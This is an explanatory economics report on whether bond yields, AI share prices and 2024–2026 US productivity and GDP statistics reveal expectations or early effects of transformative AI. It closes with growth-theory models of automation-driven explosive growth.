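Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the yearly rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), *σ* is their aversion to uneven consumption, and *g* is expected consumption growth. Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if *σ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *σ* is 2.

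If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. With a *σ* of 2, the rates would be 5% and 41%.

These figures assume that people are certain about growth. If investors instead see a 10% chance of 20% annual growth over the next ten years and otherwise expect 2%, the ten-year real rate rises only from 3.0% to 3.9% with *σ* at 1. With a 50% chance, it rises to 8.4%. The small chance has little effect because a bond's payments are worth little in a future where everyone is rich, so its price depends mainly on the ordinary future. Low rates are therefore evidence against widespread confidence in an early transformation, but investors could still give it a one-in-ten chance.

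In a forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues put published AI forecasts into a fuller version of this model. They used Ajeya Cotra's 2022 estimates, which gave transformative AI a 2% to 4% chance of arriving in any one year. The model's 30-year real rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. A 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points. The actual rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The results were similar whether the AI brought growth or extinction.

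### Evidence from past growth and saving

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They found a similar link across 89 countries, using professional forecasts of inflation to calculate real rates. Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which central banks move to steer the economy.

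The main comparison contains less evidence than its many data points suggest. The oldest series, Britain's, starts in 1985 and so covers fewer than two separate 20-year periods, and growth in the four countries moves together. None of these countries grew at anything like 20% a year, so the claim about explosive growth rests on theory.

Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for evidence of how expecting death affects behavior. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that investors would notice a risk to all of humanity.

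### Real yields in 2026

The US government sells bonds called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, whose face value rises with consumer prices. Their yield therefore directly measures the real interest rate.

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 31 March 2026 | – | 2.75% |
| 23 July 2026 (auction) | 2.44% | – |
| September 2026 (auction) | 2.65% | – |
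| 19 November 2026 (auction) | 2.90% | – |
| 23 November 2026 | 2.78% | 3.19% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | – |

The March figure comes from the Mercatus Center's interview with Halperin, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The auction results come from aktiencheck.de's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), which notes that the November result was the highest for a 10-year TIPS since July 2002. The other late figures come from aktiencheck.de's *US-Anleihen* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

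The 30-year real yield rose by 1.6 percentage points in four years, as believers in early transformative AI would predict. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the yield, and a 45% chance adds about 3. If AI explained the entire rise, investors would now be assigning about a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2043.

But AI probably doesn't explain the entire rise. Another *US-Anleihen* report shows the ordinary 10-year yield rising from 3.96% on 27 February to 5.31% on 5 October. The rise began after the start of the Iran war, which raised oil prices and made investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*.

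Higher expected inflation was not the main direct cause of the rise in yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise had appeared in the yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) by late September. In November, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields implied average inflation of only about 2.15% over the next ten years, although prices had risen 3.8% over the previous year. Current inflation could still raise real yields indirectly, because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to bring it down.

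Government borrowing is another likely cause. The US federal deficit was $1.99 trillion in the 2026 financial year. Robin Brooks of the Brookings Institution argues that investors want extra compensation for holding the debt of a government whose finances are getting worse. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* instead attributes higher yields to technology companies' borrowing for data centres. But the bonds that the hyperscalers and Oracle sold in the first nine months of 2026, scaled up to a year, come to only about a seventh of the deficit.

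Brooks treated November's fall in AI shares as a test of the two explanations. He reasoned that if the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, the yield that investors expected on a 10-year bond bought ten years later should have fallen too. It didn't, though shorter-term yields did. This is some evidence against the AI explanation, but a week of falling share prices doesn't cancel data-centre projects or the loans that pay for them.

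Purely American explanations may also be incomplete. Haver Analytics reports that the average estimated neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy, has recovered to about 1.2% across eleven advanced economies, its highest since before the 2008 financial crisis. But heavy American borrowing could have contributed to the rise elsewhere, since lenders can move money between countries.

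AI can raise yields even if no investor expects a takeoff, because data-centre builders compete for savings and buy equipment and labour. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair, said in November that this was pushing up demand and inflation, according to a later *US-Anleihen* report. The effect comes from current spending and could disappear if construction slowed.

### Bond yields around new AI models

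Looking at bond yields when news about AI arrives is one way to separate AI's effect from these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

Yields fell after AI releases, although good news about AI should have raised them if investors thought as the Ramsey rule assumes. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

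To test whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. The fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days before or after a release (p = 0.039 after a correction for testing many bonds), but not within 30 (p = 0.13).

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The predicted date of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to bring AI closer, and that fall was significant in both windows. Yields showed no clear change around the other 13.

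The result deserves some caution. Yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders had early access to the models, which could explain the early falls, but other news could also have caused them. Leaving out any one release hardly changes the result, though leaving out certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

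The total effect also seems too large. Thirty declines of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, or somewhat less because the periods overlap. Yet the 10-year real yield was about 1.8% in November 2025, slightly higher than at the end of 2022, so other forces would have had to raise it by slightly more than the releases lowered it. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the 30 releases together would have cut expected consumption growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe when investors were investing heavily in AI.

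Later work supports the direction of the effect. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the large bond manager PIMCO, also finds that long-term rates tended to fall around major releases, though it looks at many of the same events. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that rates fell when developers kept a model's trained parameters private but rose when they published them for anyone to use. This may be because investors expect private models to concentrate the gains among fewer people.

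### When faster growth lowers interest rates

Much of the disagreement is about who would receive the gains from AI. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI replaces most human labour and shifts income from workers to shareholders. Workers expect to become poorer, so they buy bonds as safe savings, which pushes yields down. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe real rate falls to near zero.

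Chow and colleagues answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that wealthy investors have more influence on prices, so if the rich expect to get richer and so save less, rates will rise even if everyone else gains nothing. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without broad benefits. Their reply works if the winners set the price of safe bonds, but the losers set it in Maresca's model.

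Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In it, people compete before AI arrives for a share of the income it will generate, which drives interest rates up. Blockworks reports the forecast rate as 16%. Two plausible sets of assumptions about the same technology can therefore produce a rate of 16% or one near zero.

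Good news about AI could also lower yields in other ways. Rich households might save most of their gains, which would increase the supply of savings. Future inventions could also give people a reason to save. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to be on sale in 2040 might save more now to buy it, even if they also expect to be richer.

Government finances offer another explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default changed little around model releases. That price should have fallen if investors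 thought the debt had become safer.

Under these theories, the low yields of 2022 are weaker evidence against early transformative AI than they first appeared, and the higher yields of 2026 are weaker evidence for it.

### Whether investors would correct a mistake

Chow and colleagues' argument also depends on investors being able to profit when long-term rates are wrong. The price of a typical long-term inflation-linked bond fund falls by about 20% when real yields rise by 1 percentage point. Someone who bet against such a fund before a 3-point rise would therefore gain about 60%.

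That profit is only useful if it arrives while money still matters. The reply *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis) argues that a bet on early AI ties up an investor's money until they are dead or too rich to care. An investor who expects early AI would do better to spend more now, but one person's extra spending barely affects interest rates. A reader's comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by Chow and colleagues, adds that no financial analyst earns a living by working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

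The objection is stronger for a fast takeoff than for a gradual one. If growth rose over ten years, other investors would notice and yields would rise, so people who had bet early could profit. If AI went from useful to overwhelming in six months, yields might not have time to adjust. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception but think it requires considerable distrust of financial markets. Ordinary bond yields may therefore be better evidence against an imminent gradual takeoff than against an imminent fast one.

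### What share prices add

AI companies' share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates because more factors affect them. Chow and colleagues point out that expected growth would tend to raise share prices, while expected extinction would lower them. Even the effect of growth alone is uncertain, because growth would also tend to raise interest rates, which reduces today's value of future profits.

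This follows from a standard formula, in which a share that pays a dividend *D*, growing forever at rate *g*, is worth *D* / (*r* − *g*) if investors require a return of *r*. If we ignore risk, *r* = *ρ* + *σg*. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 2. With 2% growth, the required return is 5% and a $1 dividend makes the share worth $33. With 3% growth, the required return is 7% and the share is worth only $25, so faster growth lowers the price of the average share.

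A particular company can still gain from faster growth if its profits outpace the economy. But a high valuation for an AI developer might mean only that investors expect its sales to grow rapidly. In 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when its revenue run rate was just over $5 billion, a ratio of about 36. By the end of October 2026, its run rate was $81 billion, so the 2025 valuation was only 2.3 times revenue. Investors who foresaw that growth had good reason to pay the 2025 price, whether or not they expected superintelligence.

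Investors might also pay a high price for a small chance of an enormous profit. A 2% chance that a company will be worth $50 trillion has the same expected value as a certainty that it will be worth $1 trillion. Others may buy AI shares as insurance. A programmer who fears that AI will take her job could buy shares in a chip maker because they would pay off if it did, and she might accept a poor average return for that protection.

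Chip makers' share prices haven't responded clearly to AI progress either. Andrews and Farboodi found that the share price of Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use, mostly moved in much the same way around model releases as around random dates, and so did the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors may already have expected the progress, or different effects may have cancelled each other out.

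AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, shortly after three of the four hyperscalers reported negative free cash flow for the third quarter. The Business Times' *Treasuries eye longest rally in five months on haven demand* reported on 20 November that global shares were heading for their longest losing streak in more than three years, as investors reconsidered AI valuations and the cost of the build-out. On 25 November, futures on the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 fell about 3% before the stock market opened.

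This judgement was more about profits than about what AI can do. A company may build excellent models and still be a bad investment if competitors drive down prices or its data centres cost too much. The high real yields described above also reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. If the return investors require rises from 8% to 9%, a profit due in ten years loses about 9% of its value today, even if the profit is just as likely.

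Bond yields fell during the sell-off as investors moved money into safer assets. Someone using the Ramsey rule could read this as lower expected growth. Yields also fell around the model releases that seemed to bring AI closer, so a fall in yields is not a reliable sign of whether investors have become more optimistic or less optimistic.

### Early or late, fast or gradual

Even if the Ramsey rule held perfectly, interest rates would be a better guide to the date of a takeoff than to its speed. Chow and colleagues say that takeoff speed doesn't affect their argument, because it depends on people's wealth when the bond pays out.

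If investors are sure that a gradual takeoff will make consumption grow by 5% a year from now on, then with *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the real rate is 6% for bonds of every length. The rate is the same if they expect ordinary growth of 2% but see a 3% chance each year of a sudden takeoff that leaves everyone either dead or too rich to care about bond payments, because they then demand an extra 3% a year to lend. Bond yields therefore can't show which of these two futures investors expect.

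Yields could show how fast takeoff would be if investors agreed on when it would happen. Suppose they all expect consumption to be 2.4 times today's level in ten years. It could grow by 9% every year, or by 2% for eight years and then by 42% for two. The 10-year real rate is about 10% in both cases, but the 5-year rate is 10% in the first and only 3% in the second. In November 2026, real yields were 2.58% for five years and 3.19% for thirty. The usual extra return for tying money up for longer could explain that small a difference by itself.

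A takeoff that starts in 2045 would leave today's 10-year yields almost unchanged however fast it was, because those bonds mature long before then. In the interview for the Mercatus Center, Halperin said that yields are evidence against growth of 30% a year any time soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for the United States, and it could be the early part of a gradual takeoff.

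## Output and productivity statistics through 2026

National statistics record growth that has already happened, unlike bond prices, which reflect the growth investors expect. In the United States, output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but total output has grown at close to its usual pace. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the faster productivity growth.

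### What has accelerated and what hasn't

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. That matches the average since 1947, so productivity growth has recovered from a slow period but is not unusually fast.

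The next table compares the recent record with the computer and internet boom. The boom's labour productivity growth comes from an essay by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for total factor productivity (TFP) come from its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), except the latest figure for 2025, which is from its *Productivity* page. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rows come from Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

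| Yearly growth | Boom years | Slow years | Recent years | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity (bureau) | Nearly 3.0% (1995–2004) | 1.5% (2007–19) | 2.2% (end of 2019 to third quarter 2026) | 2.1% (to third quarter 2026) |
| Labour productivity (San Francisco Fed) | 3.3% (1996–2004) | 1.5% (2005–22) | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) | – |
| TFP (bureau) | 0.9% (1990–2000), 1.3% (2000–07) | 0.6% (2007–19) | 1.0% (2019–25) | 0.9% (2025) |
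| TFP (San Francisco Fed) | 2% (1996–2004) | 0.5% (2005–22) | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) | – |

Total output has hardly accelerated. Li reports that real GDP grew by 2.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, close to the 2% that the bank considers the long-run trend. That estimate predates a September revision that raised business output, so the current figure is probably a little higher. Nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, increased their output by 2.3% over the year to the third quarter. World output has kept growing at roughly 3% a year.

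Productivity could improve without much faster GDP growth because Americans' working hours have barely increased. In the 1990s, hours in private businesses grew by 1.7% a year and output by 4.0%. Between 2019 and 2025, hours grew by 0.5% a year and output by 2.7%.

The improvement in TFP is smaller, and its size depends on who measures it. The bureau attributes more than half of the 0.7-point rise in labour productivity growth since 2007–19 to TFP, whereas the San Francisco Fed attributes only 0.2 points of a one-point rise to it. The Fed removes the effect of companies using their existing staff and machines more intensively, while the bureau includes that effect in TFP. More intensive use and new investment together have added 1.3 points a year to labour productivity since 2023, nearly twice their earlier contribution.

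The data-centre boom does not show up clearly in the bureau's capital figures. The total stock of capital that private businesses use grew by 2.7% in 2025, the same rate as in 2023 and 2024. Computers and similar equipment contributed less to its growth in 2024 than in 2019. The 2025 estimate is rough because the bureau sorts capital into only six types for the latest year, compared with 90 for earlier years. The estimate could therefore miss a shift from ordinary equipment to AI chips.

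The share of business output that goes to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share would be expected to fall if AI were replacing workers, but inflation can also lower it when wages lag behind prices. Labour costs per unit of output rose 2.4% over the year, so businesses' prices must have risen faster than that for the share to fall. Revisions can also change which quarter has the lowest share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics earlier reported 52.8% for the second quarter, and must since have revised that figure upwards for 53.0% to be the lowest.

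### Why one quarter says little

The 3.6% figure is an annualised rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the quarter. Annualising also magnifies errors. If statisticians later revise the quarter's output up by 0.25%, the annualised growth rate rises by a percentage point.

Revisions of nearly that size are common. On 5 November the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, because new data showed higher output. It also raised its estimates for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each, to 3.2% and 2.3%. The third-quarter figure is preliminary, and a revision is due on 8 December.

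Quarterly and yearly productivity growth can move in opposite directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics at one point estimated that productivity grew at an annualised rate of just 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and was 2.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartz (2026). By the third quarter, the quarterly rate had risen to 3.6% and the yearly rate had fallen to 2.1%. One reason is that the yearly rate no longer included growth from the strong third quarter of 2025. The January edition of the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 4.9%, though productivity was then only 1.9% higher than a year before.

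The business cycle also causes swings in productivity that last longer than a quarter. When orders pick up, a factory can get more from its existing staff before hiring, so output per hour rises. In a recession, companies tend to lay off younger and less educated workers first, which raises the average productivity of those who remain. This happened in 2020 and partly reversed in 2021. The bureau therefore prefers to compare whole business cycles, but the present cycle isn't over and includes the pandemic. Syverson avoids most of the pandemic's swings by starting in mid-2022, and also gets about 2.2% a year.

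### Does AI explain the stronger productivity?

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. His evidence, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, was that statisticians had cut their count of new jobs by about 403,000 while GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. He estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025. Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a financial interest in the question.

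Later data weakened Brynjolfsson's case. The first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, and the bureau now puts productivity growth for the whole year at 2.3%. Fortune (2026) contrasts him with Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who joked that AI was everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data.

Productivity had begun to grow faster by mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release that November and while AI investment was still small, which makes it hard to give AI most of the credit. Syverson points out that Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates, which could have moved workers to better employers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, likewise concludes that the pickup probably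 reflects causes older than generative AI. AI could still have contributed later, after the original boost had faded.

Changes in who is working may also explain some of the growth in measured productivity. *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, an Economist article in Mint, argues that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from relatively unproductive industries such as farming and construction. This raises average productivity even if nobody works more efficiently. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* says official data may also miss the hours of unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the missing hours grew by 0.5% of total hours in a year, measured productivity growth would be about 0.5 percentage points too high.

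CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent productivity growth with 2009, when companies cut hours faster than output, and contrasts it with the 1990s, when both output and hours rose. The comparison with 2009 goes too far, because the latest revisions show that hours were flat in 2024 and rose by 0.4% in 2025. But the contrast with the 1990s holds, because hours grew much faster then than they have recently, while productivity also rose.

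Several economists have tested whether productivity improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson multiplied each industry's productivity growth by its share of working hours, then compared 2019–25 with 2007–19. Industries with more AI users tended to improve more, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because it improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against leaving out an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

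Li similarly compared 2024–25 with 2006–19. Professional services contributed more to growth in 2024–25, but information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, didn't. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in industries more exposed to AI, but the gap was about as wide before generative AI arrived.

*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In its main statistical model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The result is less reliable when the paper assumes a different date for when AI came into wide use. The comparison covers so few industries that one unusual industry or a different starting date can change the result.

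Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no clear link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses. Both findings can be true if those uses are a small share of all work. If they made up 2%, for example, a 30% gain in each would raise total productivity by only about 0.6%.

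Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once advised President Obama, takes a middle position, estimating that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). If productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year instead of the 2.1% he estimates, it would now be about 4% lower, so AI would explain roughly an eighth of that difference. Furman expects growth of about 2.5% a year and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

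Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, also interviewed by 冯, sees no contribution from AI. He calculated that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 didn't come from TFP and that TFP was falling in 2026. The bureau attributes half of the 2024 gain to TFP, which contradicts his first claim. He gave his view of 2026 in July, before the bureau raised its second-quarter estimate and published strong third-quarter figures.

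Even a real boom would be hard to recognise this early. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into long spells of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, labour productivity implied a 57% chance that the United States was in a high-growth spell, and TFP implied a 21% chance. September's upward revisions might raise the 57% somewhat.

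The bank also ran the model on data ending in 1997, to see what economists could have known during the 1990s boom. The chance of a high-growth spell was rising, and labour productivity again gave the more optimistic estimate, but neither measure was conclusive. Economists at the time would have known even less, because they had only unrevised figures.

### How data centres enter GDP

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because construction is itself output. Statisticians add up spending as follows:

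GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre in Ohio, including $60 for chips and servers made in Asia. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60, and US GDP rises by $40. That $40 is the value of what American builders, electricians and equipment makers produced. Subtracting imports only removes foreign output that statisticians already counted in investment.

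GDP growth depends on the change in spending. If the company spends another $100 the next year, it again contributes $40 to the level of GDP but nothing to its growth. To raise GDP by a further $20, it would have to spend $150, of which $90 would go to imports. A data-centre boom therefore stops contributing to growth once spending levels off, even at a high level.

Estimates of how much AI contributed to US growth in 2025 disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat imports. Furman estimated that data centres and related investment provided about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of the year, without subtracting imported equipment. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* also cites an estimate of 39%. Goldman Sachs economists, who did subtract imports, concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference. Imports matter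 because computing equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of a data centre's cost, and much of it is made abroad.

A rough calculation from the four hyperscalers' accounts gives a figure nearer the low end. Their capital spending rose by about $126 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of a $31 trillion economy. GDP grew by 2.2% that year according to the first official estimate, so the increase equals about 18% of growth before subtracting imports. If 60% of the increase went on imports, the share falls to about 7%. Including other companies' data centres would raise the share, and excluding the hyperscalers' construction abroad and non-AI spending would lower it.

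Estimates also depend on which categories are included. Some include software and ordinary office computers, although much of that spending would have happened without AI. Soto and colleagues include software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtract an estimate of imports. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the contribution varied greatly between quarters as equipment shipments arrived. An industry's share of growth is also misleading when growth is slow. If the economy grows by only 0.5%, an industry that adds 0.4 percentage points provides 80% of the growth.

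These estimates leave out indirect effects. Rising AI share prices may encourage people to spend more, while data centres may raise the cost of electricity, memory chips and loans for everyone else. The estimates also don't measure how much work AI saves the companies that use it.

### What companies report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only about 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year.

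Those answers may already be out of date. The paper appeared early in 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about eight times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. Executives may also fail to notice small gains, or may judge productivity by profits, which fall if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, including very small ones. It asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). An older version of the question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services and gave much lower figures, so part of any increase measured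 across both versions comes from the change in wording.

Differences in firm size help explain the gap between 22% and 70%. Most American businesses are tiny, and Soto and colleagues show that larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. Employees also use it without a company-wide decision. Alex Bick of the St Louis Fed and his co-authors estimate, in a survey-based tracker cited by Mint, that 41% of American workers use generative AI in their jobs.

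McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey is an online poll of managers, not a random sample of firms, and the managers judge for themselves how much profit to attribute to AI.

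*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and also found widespread but shallow use of AI. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The benefits came mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs. An article on the same research, carried by RIETI, adds that most firms rent AI from outside suppliers instead of building their own. Much of the investment therefore appears in cloud companies' accounts, even when the benefits go to their customers.

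The survey figures are compatible with the weak evidence in national statistics. As an illustration, take Bick's 41% of workers and assume that they use AI for a tenth of their working hours and finish that work in 25% less time. The total saving is

0.41 × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 1.0% of all working hours

Spread over three years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if workers used the saved time to produce more. The bureau's latest revision to annual productivity growth was almost that large.

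### How large an effect to expect

Economists use the same reasoning to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy. For small changes, the gain in TFP is approximately the affected tasks' share of output multiplied by the percentage by which AI lowers their cost. If AI cuts costs by 20% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP rises by about 1%.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took four figures from earlier research:

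1. AI could affect about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
3. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task, the average from experiments with writers and customer-service staff.
4. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.

Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to a little over 0.5%, because the experiments tested easy tasks and AI would probably save less on hard ones.

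The 23% figure now looks particularly low. It comes from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a custom system to automate a small amount of work. A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent is much easier to set up. The 27% saving comes from experiments with much weaker models than those on sale in 2026, although newer experiments might still overstate what companies save in practice.

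The next table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and changes them one at a time. The higher values are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Tasks AI could affect | Share automated profitably | Labour-cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Wider use | 19.9% | 80% | 27% | 2.3% | 0.2 points |
| Larger savings as well | 19.9% | 80% | 60% | 5.1% | 0.5 points |
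| Twice as many tasks as well | 40% | 80% | 60% | 10.3% | 1.0 points |

None of the assumptions in the last row is outlandish, but together they make the effect about 15 times larger. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a similarly wide range in *AI and Growth* (2024) by putting other published figures into Acemoglu's formula. Their estimates ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

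Anthropic's estimate is higher still. In November 2025 it calculated that then-current AI models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth, according to the bank BMO. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its own conversations would have taken without help, which gave an average time saving of about 80%. That figure leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. In early 2026 Anthropic cut the labour productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks that Claude fails at. BMO puts most private-sector economists' estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 points, and notes that Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

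The formula works best for modest changes. It may understate the true effect because it doesn't count new products or faster scientific research. It may also overstate it, since it assumes people can always put the time AI saves to good use. If a programmer writes code twice as fast but the company still takes a month to approve it, customers get the new software only slightly sooner.

Small effects would take a long time to show in national data because productivity growth varies widely from year to year. Suppose it varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and economists know the old trend exactly. A lasting increase of 0.2 points would take about 100 years to become statistically significant. An increase of 0.5 points would take about 16 years, and one of 1 point would take four. The 1.8 points that Anthropic estimated AI could add to the old 1.5%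 trend would stand out within about two years, but productivity grew by only 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. An effect that large has therefore probably not arrived, though the estimate assumed that adoption would take a decade.

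## What growth theory predicts before an acceleration

Acemoglu's formula covers AI that makes some existing tasks cheaper. If machines could eventually do nearly every task, growth theory allows for a much larger change, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Economists disagree about how likely that is and what output would look like in the years before it.

### How automation could make growth explode

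An economy can build more machines but not more workers. If a factory doubles its machines and keeps the same staff, its output less than doubles. Each additional machine adds less output, until new investment barely replaces what wears out. In standard theory, investment alone therefore can't keep income per person growing, and continued growth depends on new ideas.

Machines that fully replace workers remove this limit. Yearly output *Y* is then proportional to the stock of machines *K*:

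Y = B × K

Here *B* is the output from each dollar's worth of machines. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output and machines lose a fraction *δ* of their value each year, then

growth of K = s × B − δ

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that invests 20% of its output. Machines lose 5% of their value a year, and each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year (*B* = 0.40). The stock of machines, and output with it, grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. So an economy without human workers need not grow unusually fast. But if better technology doubles *B*, the stock grows by 11% a year, and if *B* rises tenfold, it grows by 75% a year.

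Explosive growth happens when *B* keeps rising, which it could do if machines also did the research. Extra output would pay for more machine researchers, and their better designs would raise output again. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling of output takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite in 40 years. No real economy could do that, but growth could keep rising until a limit the model omits, such as land or energy, stopped it.

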